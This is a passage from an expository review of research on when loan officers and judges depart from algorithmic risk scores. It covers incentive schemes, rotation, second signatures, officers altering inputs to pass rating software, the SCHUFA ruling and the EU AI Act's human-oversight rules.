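A better tool can also remove an advantage that people once had over it. If a credit model starts to use social media data, a supplier's knowledge of a customer who posts there regularly becomes less valuable. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly add to the algorithm the private information that the best judges use. Judges would then no longer need to depart from the score because of that information, though they might still know other things that the tool did not.

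The results also depend on which outcome the researchers measured. The suppliers' departures look harmful when measured by credit risk among contested customers, but possibly profitable when measured by sales. The judges RAND studied look similar on recidivism but very different on the number of people they jailed. A Virginia judge who is lenient towards the young may accept some additional crime in exchange for a fairer sentence, and a study of reoffending would count the crime but not the fairness.

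Finally, the studies differ in who chose the cases. Random assignment kept judges in the mid-Atlantic city from building a good record by taking easy cases. In the trade-credit experiment, the researchers chose at random which suppliers received the slider, but each supplier chose which customers to adjust. The overall result therefore applies to suppliers who could depart where they wished, and might not hold if a manager told them to review every customer, including those they knew nothing about. The German loan officers chose both whom to consider for an override and whom to approve, so their results are the hardest to interpret.

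## Whether review and incentives improve decisions

Employers can respond to poor departures from risk scores by changing how they pay loan officers, who checks their work, or whether they may depart at all. Officers may then follow recommendations more often, put more effort into each file, or make decisions that turn out better. These effects do not always occur together, since a bank gains from an officer following the software more often only if the departures she gave up were bad ones.

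### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 at a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. The officers could overrule an algorithm.

Loan officers made the company's lending decisions until 2020. An AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and then the company brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so it could no longer offset high risks by charging more. Competition had also pushed it towards a wider range of customers, for whom soft information probably mattered more.

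The AI system now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns each application to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer who helped prepare the application. The loan officer then makes the final decision and must record the reasons.

Officers used this freedom often. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans in the study. On average, officers approved a credit line of about 162,000 yuan where the AI recommended 127,000, charged 14.5 percent interest instead of 18.2 percent, and gave borrowers 25 months to repay instead of 17.

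Chen and colleagues estimate that these changes raised profit by an average of 0.209 percent of the amount borrowed, or 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000. The standard deviation of the effect was 6.164 percentage points, and officers' changes reduced profit on about 43 percent of loans.

### How the study estimates an officer's value

Nobody can observe what a borrower would have paid on the AI's terms, so the researchers estimated it. In one of their examples, the AI recommends a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent interest, and the officer approves 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower draws 100,000, and the company earns 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much with half the credit line. The company would then have earned 3,491 yuan, which means the officer added an estimated 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 percent of the amount borrowed.

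If the borrower had needed exactly 100,000 yuan and would have drawn all of it from the AI's smaller line, the company would have earned twice 3,491, or 6,982 yuan, at the AI's higher interest rate. In that case, the officer would have cost the company 1,049 yuan.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence for their own assumption, since borrowers with larger credit lines did draw almost proportionally more. Under that assumption, ten of the 12 circumstances they examined had a detectable effect on the value officers added when all 12 were tested together. But only six did when they assumed instead that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their limit, as long as the limit allowed it.

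The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. They could have defaulted less often on a smaller loan, which is easier to repay, or more often at a higher interest rate.

### Rewarding quality as well as quantity

In the first half of 2024, the company paid officers a salary and a bonus but had no formal policy for evaluating them. The number of loans approved was an important target, and a large screen in the meeting room showed officers' progress. On July 1, the company began giving equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months.

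Chen and colleagues compared how several circumstances affected officers' contribution to profit before and after this change. They found soft information in officers' written comments, such as a note that the borrower's son would help repay the loan. They also looked for agency problems, where an officer's interests differ from the employer's. An officer might favour someone from the same province, neglect to check on customer officers in remote areas, or approve weak applications to catch up with colleagues.

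The researchers used two signs of distrust in the algorithm. One was that the borrower already owed money to other lenders, a complicated case that they expect an AI to handle better than a person. The other was that the officer asked for documents the AI had already processed. They used busy hours and days around public holidays as signs of fatigue.

Each figure in the table compares loans where the circumstance was present with other loans, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. A negative figure means officers added less value, or destroyed more.

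| Circumstance | January–June | July–December | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written comment | +0.26 | +0.48 | No |
| Comment on business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 | Weakly |
| Comment on family support | +0.20 | +0.79 | Yes |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or cash-flow problem | +0.40 | +0.48 | No |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.27 | +0.15 | No |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 | Yes |
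| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 | Yes |
| Officer behind colleagues that day | −0.60 | −0.94 | Yes |
| Borrower owes other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 | Yes |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | −0.35 | −0.74 | Weakly |
| Approval at the busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 | Yes |
| Approval around a public holiday | −0.22 | −0.85 | No |

Soft information became more valuable after July, but the change was clear only for information about family support and weaker for information about business prospects. An officer who is held accountable for defaults has more reason to ask whether a borrower's family will pay. Two of the three agency problems also became much smaller.

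The pressure to keep up with colleagues did more harm than before. Half of an officer's evaluation still depended on the number of loans, so an officer who fell behind had to catch up while worrying about defaults.

Distrust of the algorithm also became more costly. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model", and officers who believe this may rely on themselves even more when a default could reduce their pay. But the two signs of distrust are indirect, since an officer who asks to see a bank statement again may suspect forgery rather than distrust the algorithm.

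The problems that eased affected far fewer loans than some of those that grew worse. The officer and borrower came from the same province in 5 percent of loans, and customer officers worked in remote areas in 13 percent. By contrast, the officer was behind colleagues in 41 percent of loans, and the borrower owed other lenders in 38 percent. Chen and colleagues do not report whether officers' average contribution rose or fell after July, so their results do not show whether the policy raised profit overall.

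### What else changed that summer

The company applied the new policy to all its officers at once, so there was no comparison group. By July, the officers had also spent six more months learning how to work with the AI's recommendations.

At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that brings in applications. One executive had previously run both. An officer whose boss no longer has to increase sales may feel freer to refuse a weak applicant, so the reorganisation could have reduced the agency problems even without a new evaluation policy.

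The loans in the two halves of the year may also differ. The researchers left out 6,791 loans because some repayments were not yet due when the data were collected. Loans made late in the year were probably more likely to be left out, and the final sample has 11,375 loans from the first half but only 7,115 from the second. If borrowers with short repayment schedules differ from the rest, some of the apparent change in officers' decisions may reflect a change in the sample.

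The data exclude refused applicants because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping their records. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse someone the AI accepts, so most of the missing applicants were rejected by both. But a policy that penalises defaults could make officers more cautious about lending against the AI's advice, and the data would not show whether they refused good customers as a result.

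The study measures estimated profit but does not test whether the new policy reduced defaults, which the policy penalises. Few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal, partly because of the company's collection methods, which may include shaming borrowers by contacting their relatives and business associates.

### Paying for volume

A change in the opposite direction, from a fixed salary to pay for volume, had clearer effects. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) examined a pilot programme at one of the largest commercial banks in the United States. In January 2005, the bank cut the salaries of about half its small-business loan officers in New England by 20 percent and added a bonus based half on the total amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on the speed of decisions.

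The bank selected officers for the new pay according to which of two old computer systems held their personnel records. The selection was unrelated to performance, though not random, and the two groups received similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004. The differences that appeared in 2005 are therefore good evidence of the new pay's effects.

Management had hoped the bonus would encourage officers to find new customers, but the number of applications did not detectably increase, so there is little sign of extra effort. Officers instead approved about 31 percent more loans, and the average loan was about 15 percent larger. They lent more than the customer had requested in 17 percent of cases, compared with about 3.5 percent among officers on a fixed salary.

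The default rate rose by 24 percent, although the borrowers' credit scores looked no worse. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked unfavourable soft information. For example, an officer who doubted a borrower's plans after an interview could still approve the loan, and the file would look sound.

The bank already had several controls that might have prevented this. Officers had to justify deviations from the bank's usual practices, and the branch manager took part in credit decisions. Officers also became ineligible for the bonus if reviewers found unsatisfactory underwriting in more than 5 percent of the loans they approved. This process accountability did not stop the rise in defaults, perhaps because reviewers cannot easily detect doubts that officers did not record.

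The bank's risk managers noticed the problem because they tracked results every month. In early 2006, they reported higher defaults than expected, and the bank returned everyone to a fixed salary. The programme covered enough loans for a pattern to emerge within a year, which would have been much harder to see in one officer's results.

Two versions of the study differ on how officers made their decisions. Agarwal and Ben-David's 2013 draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, reports that officers' own risk ratings doubled in importance. The later version reports that these ratings lost about two thirds of their weight, while the weight of outside credit scores nearly doubled. Both versions find more lending and more defaults, so those results are more reliable than the explanation for them.

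More defaults do not necessarily mean less profit. The 2013 draft estimates that loans made under the bonus did not lose money on average, but that the additional loans it encouraged did lose money.

### Paying for results

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested several kinds of pay on 206 experienced loan officers in India. The officers reviewed real applications that a lender had processed earlier, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Each session contained six files: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one from an applicant the lender had refused.

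In the basic contract, an officer received 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining a loan. She could therefore expect to earn more by approving a loan whenever she thought the chance of default was below 50 percent, so an officer who cared only about the money would approve some very risky loans.

Suppose the contract also took 80 rupees from her for each approved loan that defaulted. Approving a loan would then earn her 20 × (1 − *p*) − 80 × *p*, which is more than 10 rupees only when *p* is below 10 percent. A bonus for every approved loan would give her no financial reason to decline anyone.

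Even officers in the experiment who received a bonus for every loan declined some applicants, which suggests that they cared about their reputations. But pay had a large effect. Compared with the basic contract, contracts that rewarded repayment and penalised default raised profit per loan by up to 3.5 percent of the median loan size, or about $220. Bonuses for volume lowered it by up to 5 percent, or about $320.

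The researchers also measured effort directly. In some sessions, they gave each officer 108 rupees and charged 3 rupees for every additional section of a file the officer wanted to read. Officers kept what they did not spend. Contracts that rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones increased the effort officers put into screening applicants.

A real bank could not reproduce these conditions exactly, because it has to wait to see who defaults. When Cole and colleagues delayed the officers' payment by three months, measures of effort fell by 5 to 14 percent. They also gave some officers 200 rupees at the start, which the officers could lose by approving bad loans. These officers worked harder and became more cautious, but profit changed only moderately.

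Pay also affected how risky the loans looked to officers. Officers rated each applicant from 0 to 100, and a bonus for volume made their ratings up to 0.3 standard deviations better for loans of the same quality. The ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers had told them that the staff running the sessions would not review the ratings. The officers may therefore have persuaded themselves that the loans were safer. If a bank relied on such ratings to check its lending, its portfolio would look safer when its officers were taking more risk.

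The experiment shows that paying for results can increase effort and improve outcomes, but it did not test whether such pay improves departures from a score, because the officers saw no algorithmic recommendation. They also could not interview applicants, so they had no chance to use the soft information that might justify a departure.

### The threat of a successor

An officer who has managed a business borrower for several years may not want to report that the company is in trouble, because her employer may think she managed it badly. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina that reduced this temptation by recommending that an officer keep the same borrower for no more than three years. Each month, officers rated every company's risk from 1 (safest) to 5.

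Hertzberg and colleagues reported in a 2008 draft that companies rated 1 and 2 at the end of a loan officer's second year with them defaulted equally often, after allowing for other banks' ratings. The officer's choice between 1 and 2 therefore added no information to those ratings. By the end of the third year, when the officer expected a successor to take over soon, the gap in default rates between the two ratings was 28 percentage points.

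The threat of a successor was enough to produce this change, since officers' ratings became more accurate even for companies that kept the same officer. The bank's second rating, which a computer calculated from financial data and repayment history, showed no similar pattern in the third year, so a sudden change in the companies themselves is an unlikely explanation.

Officers had good reason to report bad news before their successors did. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15 percent fewer companies, a sign that the bank thought less of her. But if her successor revealed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. A successor who reported bad news within six months suffered no such damage, because the problem reflected on the previous officer. Rotation had no effect on the reports of the oldest quarter of officers, who probably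 had less need to build a reputation.

The main result concerns the accuracy of officers' reports, rather than their obedience or effort. The bank also acted on the better information, since its lending decisions became more responsive to officers' ratings. A bank could review overrides in the same way, by asking a new officer to regrade a borrower whose grade her predecessor had improved. This would give the bank a second opinion long before it knew whether the borrower would default.

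Rotation works less well when the new officer cannot prove what the old one knew. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, argue that a bank cannot tell which of the two officers to blame for a bad loan if the relevant information is soft, meaning hard to verify. Suppose an officer approved a loan because she trusted the owner, and it defaults shortly after her successor takes over. She can say that he neglected the borrower, and he can say that she misjudged the owner. If both expect to escape blame, they have less reason to work hard.

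### A second signature

Banks can also require another person to approve risky loans. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) analysed 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank that required a risk manager's approval when hard information put an application above a risk threshold. Applications just above and just below the threshold were similar, except that only the riskier ones needed approval. The bank also moved the threshold during the study, which provided another comparison.

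Risk managers' involvement reduced default rates by more than 50 percent. This is strong evidence that a second signature can reduce bad lending, but the default rate does not measure any profit the bank lost because risk managers also turned away people who would have repaid.

Loan officers may change their proposals when they know that someone will check them. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that such checks led loan officers to propose inflated ratings for small businesses. The credit officers who approved the ratings expected this and reversed part of the inflation.

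A loan officer who believes a company belongs in grade 5 might propose grade 4, the safer grade, because she expects the reviewer to move it back by one. The company would then end up in the right grade, but an honest colleague who proposed grade 5 for a similar company might see it moved to grade 6. The bank's records would also be misleading, because they would show the reviewer correcting a mistake when the first officer had proposed the wrong grade on purpose.

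Giving one person clear responsibility may be a better way to obtain an honest opinion. Many Chinese banks delegated more authority to individual loan officers in 2002 and 2003. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found that a bank's internal ratings then predicted loan outcomes better. The ratings were also more informative when the loan officer had worked longer with the branch president who approved the loan. Rotating officers frequently could remove that advantage, even if it gave them a stronger reason to report bad news.

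### Obedience and results in court

Courts cannot easily copy the pay schemes that banks use, but they have the same difficulty judging whether a reform worked. Albright's Kentucky estimate, for example, shows that judges followed the legislature's recommendations more often, but it does not show whether more or fewer of the people they released missed court.

Stevenson and Doleac measured both judges' use of risk scores in Virginia and reoffending. Judges' use of the scores appeared to fade, and reoffending did not detectably fall. If the state had measured only how closely sentences followed the scores in the first few months, it would have overestimated how long the change lasted and how much good it did.

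Following risk scores more closely can also make some decisions worse. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, limiting departures from the scores could have reduced errors by the weaker judges, but it would also have prevented some of the stronger judges' best decisions.

### When officers cannot override

If a lender bans overrides, loan officers may still be able to change the information used to produce the recommendation. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found this at a large European bank, using 242,011 consumer loan applications from May 2008 to June 2010.

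The bank's software rated each applicant from 1, the best, to 24, the worst. If the rating did not meet the bank's standard, the software rejected the application. The officer could not override the rejection, but she could alter the applicant's details and ask for a new rating. Officers earned a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers defaulted. The bank also ranked officers against one another at least once a week.

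In May 2009, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from someone with a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, one step short of the 11 the bank required. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. She then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. She put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan. She was probably changing the figures to get the loan approved, since she is unlikely to have learned twice that the customer owed exactly €10,000.

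The bank had tightened its standard from 14 to 11 in January 2009 without lowering officers' sales targets. Officers had made the most extra attempts for applicants who narrowly missed 14, but after the change they made the most for those who narrowly missed 11. Applications that first received a 12 went through an average of 0.83 more attempts than before. Honest corrections do not easily explain this shift, because typing errors should not depend on the bank's lending standard.

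Default rates also point to manipulation. Among loans that ended with a rating of 11 under the new standard, 7.8 percent defaulted within a year if the officer had used one or two attempts, compared with 10.1 percent if she had used more. The gap had been larger at the old cut-off of 14, where the rates were 7.1 percent and 12.2 percent. At other ratings, where an officer had less to gain from another attempt, the rates did not differ significantly.

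Default rates were higher when officers made their attempts quickly and when they reduced the debts or costs entered for a customer. Officers could simply leave out a debt, but increasing a customer's reported income was harder because the bank could ask for documents to prove it. The bank later checked a random sample of files, but this did not stop the practice.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the 2020 version by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, also concludes that officers whose pay depends on volume manipulate ratings. Neither version shows that the ban on overrides alone caused the problem, because the bank also paid a bonus for volume and the data do not include a period when officers could override the software. An officer on a fixed salary would have had much less reason to alter the details.

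An override log at this bank would have been empty, which could easily have reassured a supervisor. The bank's official records kept only the final attempt. One risk management system stored every attempt, but the bank rarely used it, and officers generally did not know it existed.

A supervisor with access to that system could look for applications that narrowly passed after several attempts. That pattern would justify checking the file but not accusing anyone, because about 90 percent of such borrowers did not default within a year. The search would also miss some of the officers most skilled at manipulating scores. Officers with more experience of the scoring system made loans that defaulted more often, even after allowing for the number of attempts, perhaps because they knew which details to change the first time.

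Virginia's pretrial officers, whose overrides are also limited, have similar options. A lower limit might reduce recorded overrides but lead officers to express more of their disagreement through altered answers and written remarks, which a count of overrides would not include.

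## Arguments for and against penalising departures

An employer or a legislature can penalise departures on purpose. A bank might cut a loan officer's bonus when one of her overrides ends in default, or a state might discipline a judge whose release went wrong after the tool recommended detention. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The score predicts outcomes better than most of the people who use it.
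2. The recommendation is the right action for someone with that score.
3. Most departures are therefore mistakes.
4. A penalty deters bad departures more than good ones.

### Does the score predict better?

In the mid-Atlantic city, about nine in ten judges did worse than the tool. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, cite other evidence of human error. Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 20 percent of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. Other researchers found that hot weather and a sports team's recent losses, which would not change a risk score, affected judges' decisions.

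But a person who predicts worse than the score on average may still know something it leaves out. The suppliers in the trade-credit experiment made better decisions than the model about firms with almost no public record, and a penalty based on average accuracy would have discouraged those decisions too.

Defenders of penalties can reply that a manager rarely knows in advance which departures rest on real knowledge, so she has to set one rule for everyone. This argument is strong for bail hearings that last a few minutes, because judges have little chance to learn anything new. It is weaker in lending, because a lender can see when its model has almost no data about an applicant and can relax the rule for those cases.

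### Is the recommendation the right action?

The cut-off score for a recommendation is a policy choice, so better prediction does not make the recommendation right. *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights signed by more than 100 American organisations, argues that no algorithm can determine what level of risk justifies detention, and calls such decisions "fundamentally political".

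A legislature or a bank's managers have a better claim to set the cut-off than individual judges or loan officers. If every loan officer used her own cut-off, two applicants with the same score could get different answers depending on which officer handled the application. An officer who disagrees with the cut-off can ask her managers to change it.

That reply assumes the recommendation accurately reflects the policy. Xu and Dean show how a designer could instead choose recommendations to steer the person who reads them. In one example, a loan manager underestimates high chances of repayment. If he sees an estimate of 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1), he acts as though it were 67 percent (2 to 1). A designer who has learned this habit from his past decisions can show him 94 percent (16 to 1) so that he acts as though the chance were 80 percent. In another example, a judge favours women. To get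 the same decision for a man and a woman who deserve equal treatment, the designer gives the man a more favourable recommendation.

If the loan manager departed from the 94 percent figure because he suspected it was too high, he would be penalised for noticing a false number. Xu and Dean use the term "accountability laundering" for a system in which people formally make the decisions and answer for them, while the designer secretly gets the results it wants. They do not report that any lender or court does this. Their model also assumes that the algorithm can determine the ideal decision and that the person has no private information. The deception stops working if the person discovers it, because he discounts the recommendation, the designer exaggerates more, and eventually the recommendation can convey only a broad range.

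The best recommendation to give a judge may differ from the decision the algorithm should make alone. In the example from McLaughlin and Spiess in which a judge and an algorithm each see a different number, suppose again that a harmful release is four times as bad as a needless detention. An algorithm deciding alone should detain everyone whose risk it puts above 20 percent. If it is advising a judge who will add her own information, it should recommend detention only above 50 percent. If the judge also faces a departure penalty of 5 for harmful releases, the best threshold rises to between 51 and 52 percent. The right recommendation therefore depends partly on the penalty, so a designer cannot settle the recommendation first and then use it to justify the penalty.

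### Are most departures mistakes?

Suppose a loan officer working alone would decide 70 of 100 applications correctly, while the score's recommendations are correct for 80. She disagrees with the recommendation on 30 applications and is right about ten of them. If she departed from the recommendation every time she disagreed, two thirds of her departures would be mistakes. But if she departs only in the eight cases where she feels sure, and is right in six, the bank makes 84 correct decisions. That is four more than if it had followed every recommendation, even though she is less accurate than the score overall.

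Mistakes also differ in cost. Suppose a lender earns €1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €19,000 on one that defaults. An officer refuses ten applicants whom the software would approve. Eight would have repaid and two would have defaulted, so most of her departures are mistakes, but she has saved the lender a net €30,000.

The mid-Atlantic study answers both objections for that city. It measured the decisions judges made after seeing the score, not those they would have made without it, and most judges still did worse than the tool when the researchers weighted failures by their cost to society. Results may differ elsewhere. At the German savings banks, loans that officers approved using their discretion performed no differently from other loans. A bank or court would need to study its own departures before assuming that most are mistakes, and missing outcomes make such a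 study difficult.

### Does a penalty deter the right departures?

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalty grows, people eventually depart only when they are sure of the right answer, and mistaken departures disappear. Even so, a penalty can only make decisions worse in their model, because the people in it already estimate risk correctly and, apart from the penalty, weigh mistakes as their employer would. The model therefore cannot show what a penalty would do to people who misjudge risk.

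Penalties for departures are least likely to deter overconfident people. Suppose two judges each see a defendant the tool recommends detaining, and both release anyone whose risk they put at 20 percent or less. The first judge correctly estimates her defendant's risk at 15 percent. The second estimates his defendant's risk at 5 percent, but it is really 30 percent. Without a penalty, both judges release their defendants. If a penalty lowers their threshold to 10 percent, the first judge detains a defendant she should release, and the second judge's mistake remains uncorrected.

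A penalty might instead make the second judge read the file more carefully and discover his error. In the Indian lending experiment, contracts that penalised defaults increased effort, although those officers saw no algorithmic recommendations. At the Zhejiang lender, where officers saw them, favouritism caused less damage after the new evaluation policy, but apparent distrust of the algorithm caused more. A penalty is therefore easier to defend if people depart from the score to favour someone they know than if they sincerely overrate their own judgement.

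### The SCHUFA judgment

A separate objection to penalties is that European law sometimes requires a human to have real influence over a decision, however accurate the score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

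*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, applied this rule to credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions.

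The CJEU held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender, which generally lacks the information, could not explain it.

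Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment to mean that human involvement did not matter, because the people involved followed the score for almost all credit decisions. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. A lender whose staff often approve people with low scores could therefore argue that its case is different.

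A lender that penalises departures weakens that argument. If its officers approved 15 percent of applicants below the cut-off before the penalty and 1 percent after it, a low score would now lead to refusal in almost all cases, as it did in the SCHUFA case. Letting officers refuse people above the cut-off would not help, because applicants with low scores would still have almost no chance of a loan. The lender could rely on one of the exceptions, such as consent, but it would then have to let applicants ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

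### Is a penalised reviewer free to disagree?

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the person who reviews a recommendation. It imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amended timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* delays these duties until December 2, 2027.

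The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. It must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

A software company can meet many of the AI Act's human oversight requirements by adding an override button and a warning about automation bias, but it may not know whether a bank using the software cuts loan officers' bonuses for pressing the button. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause people to rely too much on AI. The bank has its own duty under *Article 26* of the Act, which requires organisations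 that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither provision mentions pay or discipline, and the duties do not yet apply, so it is unclear how courts will treat penalties for overrides. A rule that cuts an officer's bonus for every override, whatever the result, is hard to reconcile with the authority to override. A duty to give written reasons is much easier to defend, because it leaves the decision-maker free to override the score.

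A penalty only for overrides that end in default is harder to judge. The loan officer may still override the software, but if the penalty is large, her authority to do so is mainly nominal. The bank could avoid this by holding her equally responsible for defaults on loans that the software recommended.

Texas's judicial conduct commission admonished the Harris County hearing officers even though they had feared for their jobs. If European regulators took the same view, a bank that penalised officers for departing from recommendations could not use that penalty to excuse an officer who approved them automatically.

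### Scrutinising one direction only

Some civil rights groups would scrutinise departures towards detention and leave departures towards release alone. The Leadership Conference opposes pretrial risk tools, but says that a court that uses one should never let it recommend detention. The tool would recommend either immediate release or a hearing with a defence lawyer, where the prosecution would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant posed a substantial risk of flight or a specific danger. Anyone detained could appeal quickly. Judges could not depart from the tool towards release, because it would never recommend detention.

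The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cites the presumption of innocence and argues that detaining the wrong person does far more harm than erring towards release. An appeal may also be the only chance to find a mistaken detention, because no one can observe what the detained person would have done if released.

The public safety argument for scrutinising releases is that a detained defendant has a lawyer who can challenge the decision, but a person whom a released defendant later attacks had no part in the hearing and usually could not have known about it. Prosecutors can speak for the public, but in New Jersey it is harder for them to appeal than for a detained defendant. If a tool rated the defendant high risk, asking the judge to explain why she released him anyway seems a small burden compared with a possible death.

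Both arguments are reasonable, and their strength depends partly on the scrutiny judges already face. Suppose a harmful release is four times as bad as a needless detention, so a judge should release anyone whose risk is 20 percent or lower. If fear of press coverage doubles the weight she gives a harmful release, from 4 to 8, her threshold falls to 1/(1+8), or 11 percent. A review of detentions alone could correct this bias. If it doubled the weight she gives a needless detention, from 1 to 2, her threshold would return to 2/(2+8), or 20 percent. Without press coverage, the same review would raise her threshold to 2/(2+4), or 33 percent, and she would release people she should detain.

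A reviewer cannot observe whether a detention was needless, so they would have to examine whether the judge justified it. They could review releases in the same way. Reviewing releases would add to the pressure from the press, but it might also protect a judge who had good reasons for a release that ended badly.

Lending also has rules that restrict departures in only one direction, such as the European limits on upgrades. Applicants whom officers wrongly downgrade need a different protection, such as checks for discrimination in high-side overrides (rejections of applicants whose scores pass the cutoff).

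### Comparing the remedies

Several remedies would change how institutions review departures without simply penalising them.

| Remedy | What it would fix | Main cost | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review followed decisions as well as departures | People following a bad recommendation to avoid blame | More cases to review | No known trial |
| Judge the reasons before the outcome is known | Blame for bad luck | Quick reviews, which may reward good writing | Partly, in lending |
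| Approve or release a sample of people whom staff would turn down | Missing outcomes for strict departures | Extra defaults or crimes | Partly, in lending |
| Give more latitude to people with a proven record | Penalties that also stop good departures | Years of data, and less freedom for newcomers | No known trial |
| Withhold recommendations in uncertain cases | Pressure to follow weak advice | Lost information | In theory only |

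A court could review all departures and a random sample of the decisions in which judges followed the recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges departed in 18 of every 100 cases. Reviewing those 18 and a random 18 of the others would take twice as much work as reviewing the departures alone, while reviewing all 100 would take more than five times as much. If the court hid the recommendations from the reviewer, he could not be harsher on a judge for departing. He would also find some errors that a review of departures alone would miss, like the detention of S.N. in New Jersey, where the judge had followed the recommendation.

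The mortgage bank's second-signature requirement comes closest to testing early review. Risk managers assessed applications before anyone knew whether the borrower would repay, and defaults fell by more than half. But the risk managers could refuse the loan, and a reviewer who only grades an officer's reasons after the decision might have much less effect. The New England bank's reviews of underwriting, for example, did not prevent a rise in defaults.

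The cost of sampling strict departures depends on how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted. Suppose officers refuse 200 applicants above the cut-off, and the bank lends to 20 of them chosen at random. With the same €1,000 gain on each repaid loan and €19,000 loss on each default, the bank breaks even if one of the 20 defaults. If four default, it loses €60,000 but has some evidence that the officers were right. The South African lender tried something similar, though staff refused to lend to many of the applicants its software had selected. Courts would find it much harder to release people at random after a judge had called them dangerous, so comparing judges who receive similar cases is more practical.

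One argument for giving more latitude to people with a good record is that the mid-Atlantic judges' performance was fairly stable over time. But it is hard to tell who the better judges are, and harder still to assess an officer who makes a few large loans a year. New officers would also need to be allowed some overrides, perhaps on small loans, to build a record. The trade-credit experiment gave suppliers more latitude at random, so it did not test whether past success is a good basis for granting it.

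McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm make no recommendation when it is uncertain. They prove that, if the person faces no penalty in those cases, a designer can choose the cases so that the person and the algorithm together do at least as well as either alone. In their two-number example, with a departure penalty of 5, the average loss per defendant is about 0.21 when the tool always recommends release or detention. It falls to about 0.14 when the tool recommends release if its number is below one third, detention if it is above two thirds, and nothing in between. Nearly all of this gain comes from information, because the judge can infer from the lack of a recommendation that the risk is in the middle. Without any penalty, the loss would still fall from 0.20 to 0.13.

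Withholding a score that the judge would otherwise see in full is harder to justify, because the judge loses information. In another of the paper's examples, the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and the true risk is the average of the judge's number and the algorithm's. Suppose the departure penalty is half the loss from a mistake. By the paper's formulas, withholding every score between about 43 and 57 percent would recover only a quarter of the loss that the penalty causes, and would leave the judge without a score for 28 percent of defendants.

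The judge must also not be able to infer too much from a missing score. The Leadership Conference suggests that courts need not show judges any score that does not support release. A judge who knew about this policy would realise that a missing score did not support release, and might become stricter. Withholding only scores in the middle of the range avoids that problem. Lenders that send applications with mid-range scores to a human reviewer already do something similar, though the reviewer may still see the score.
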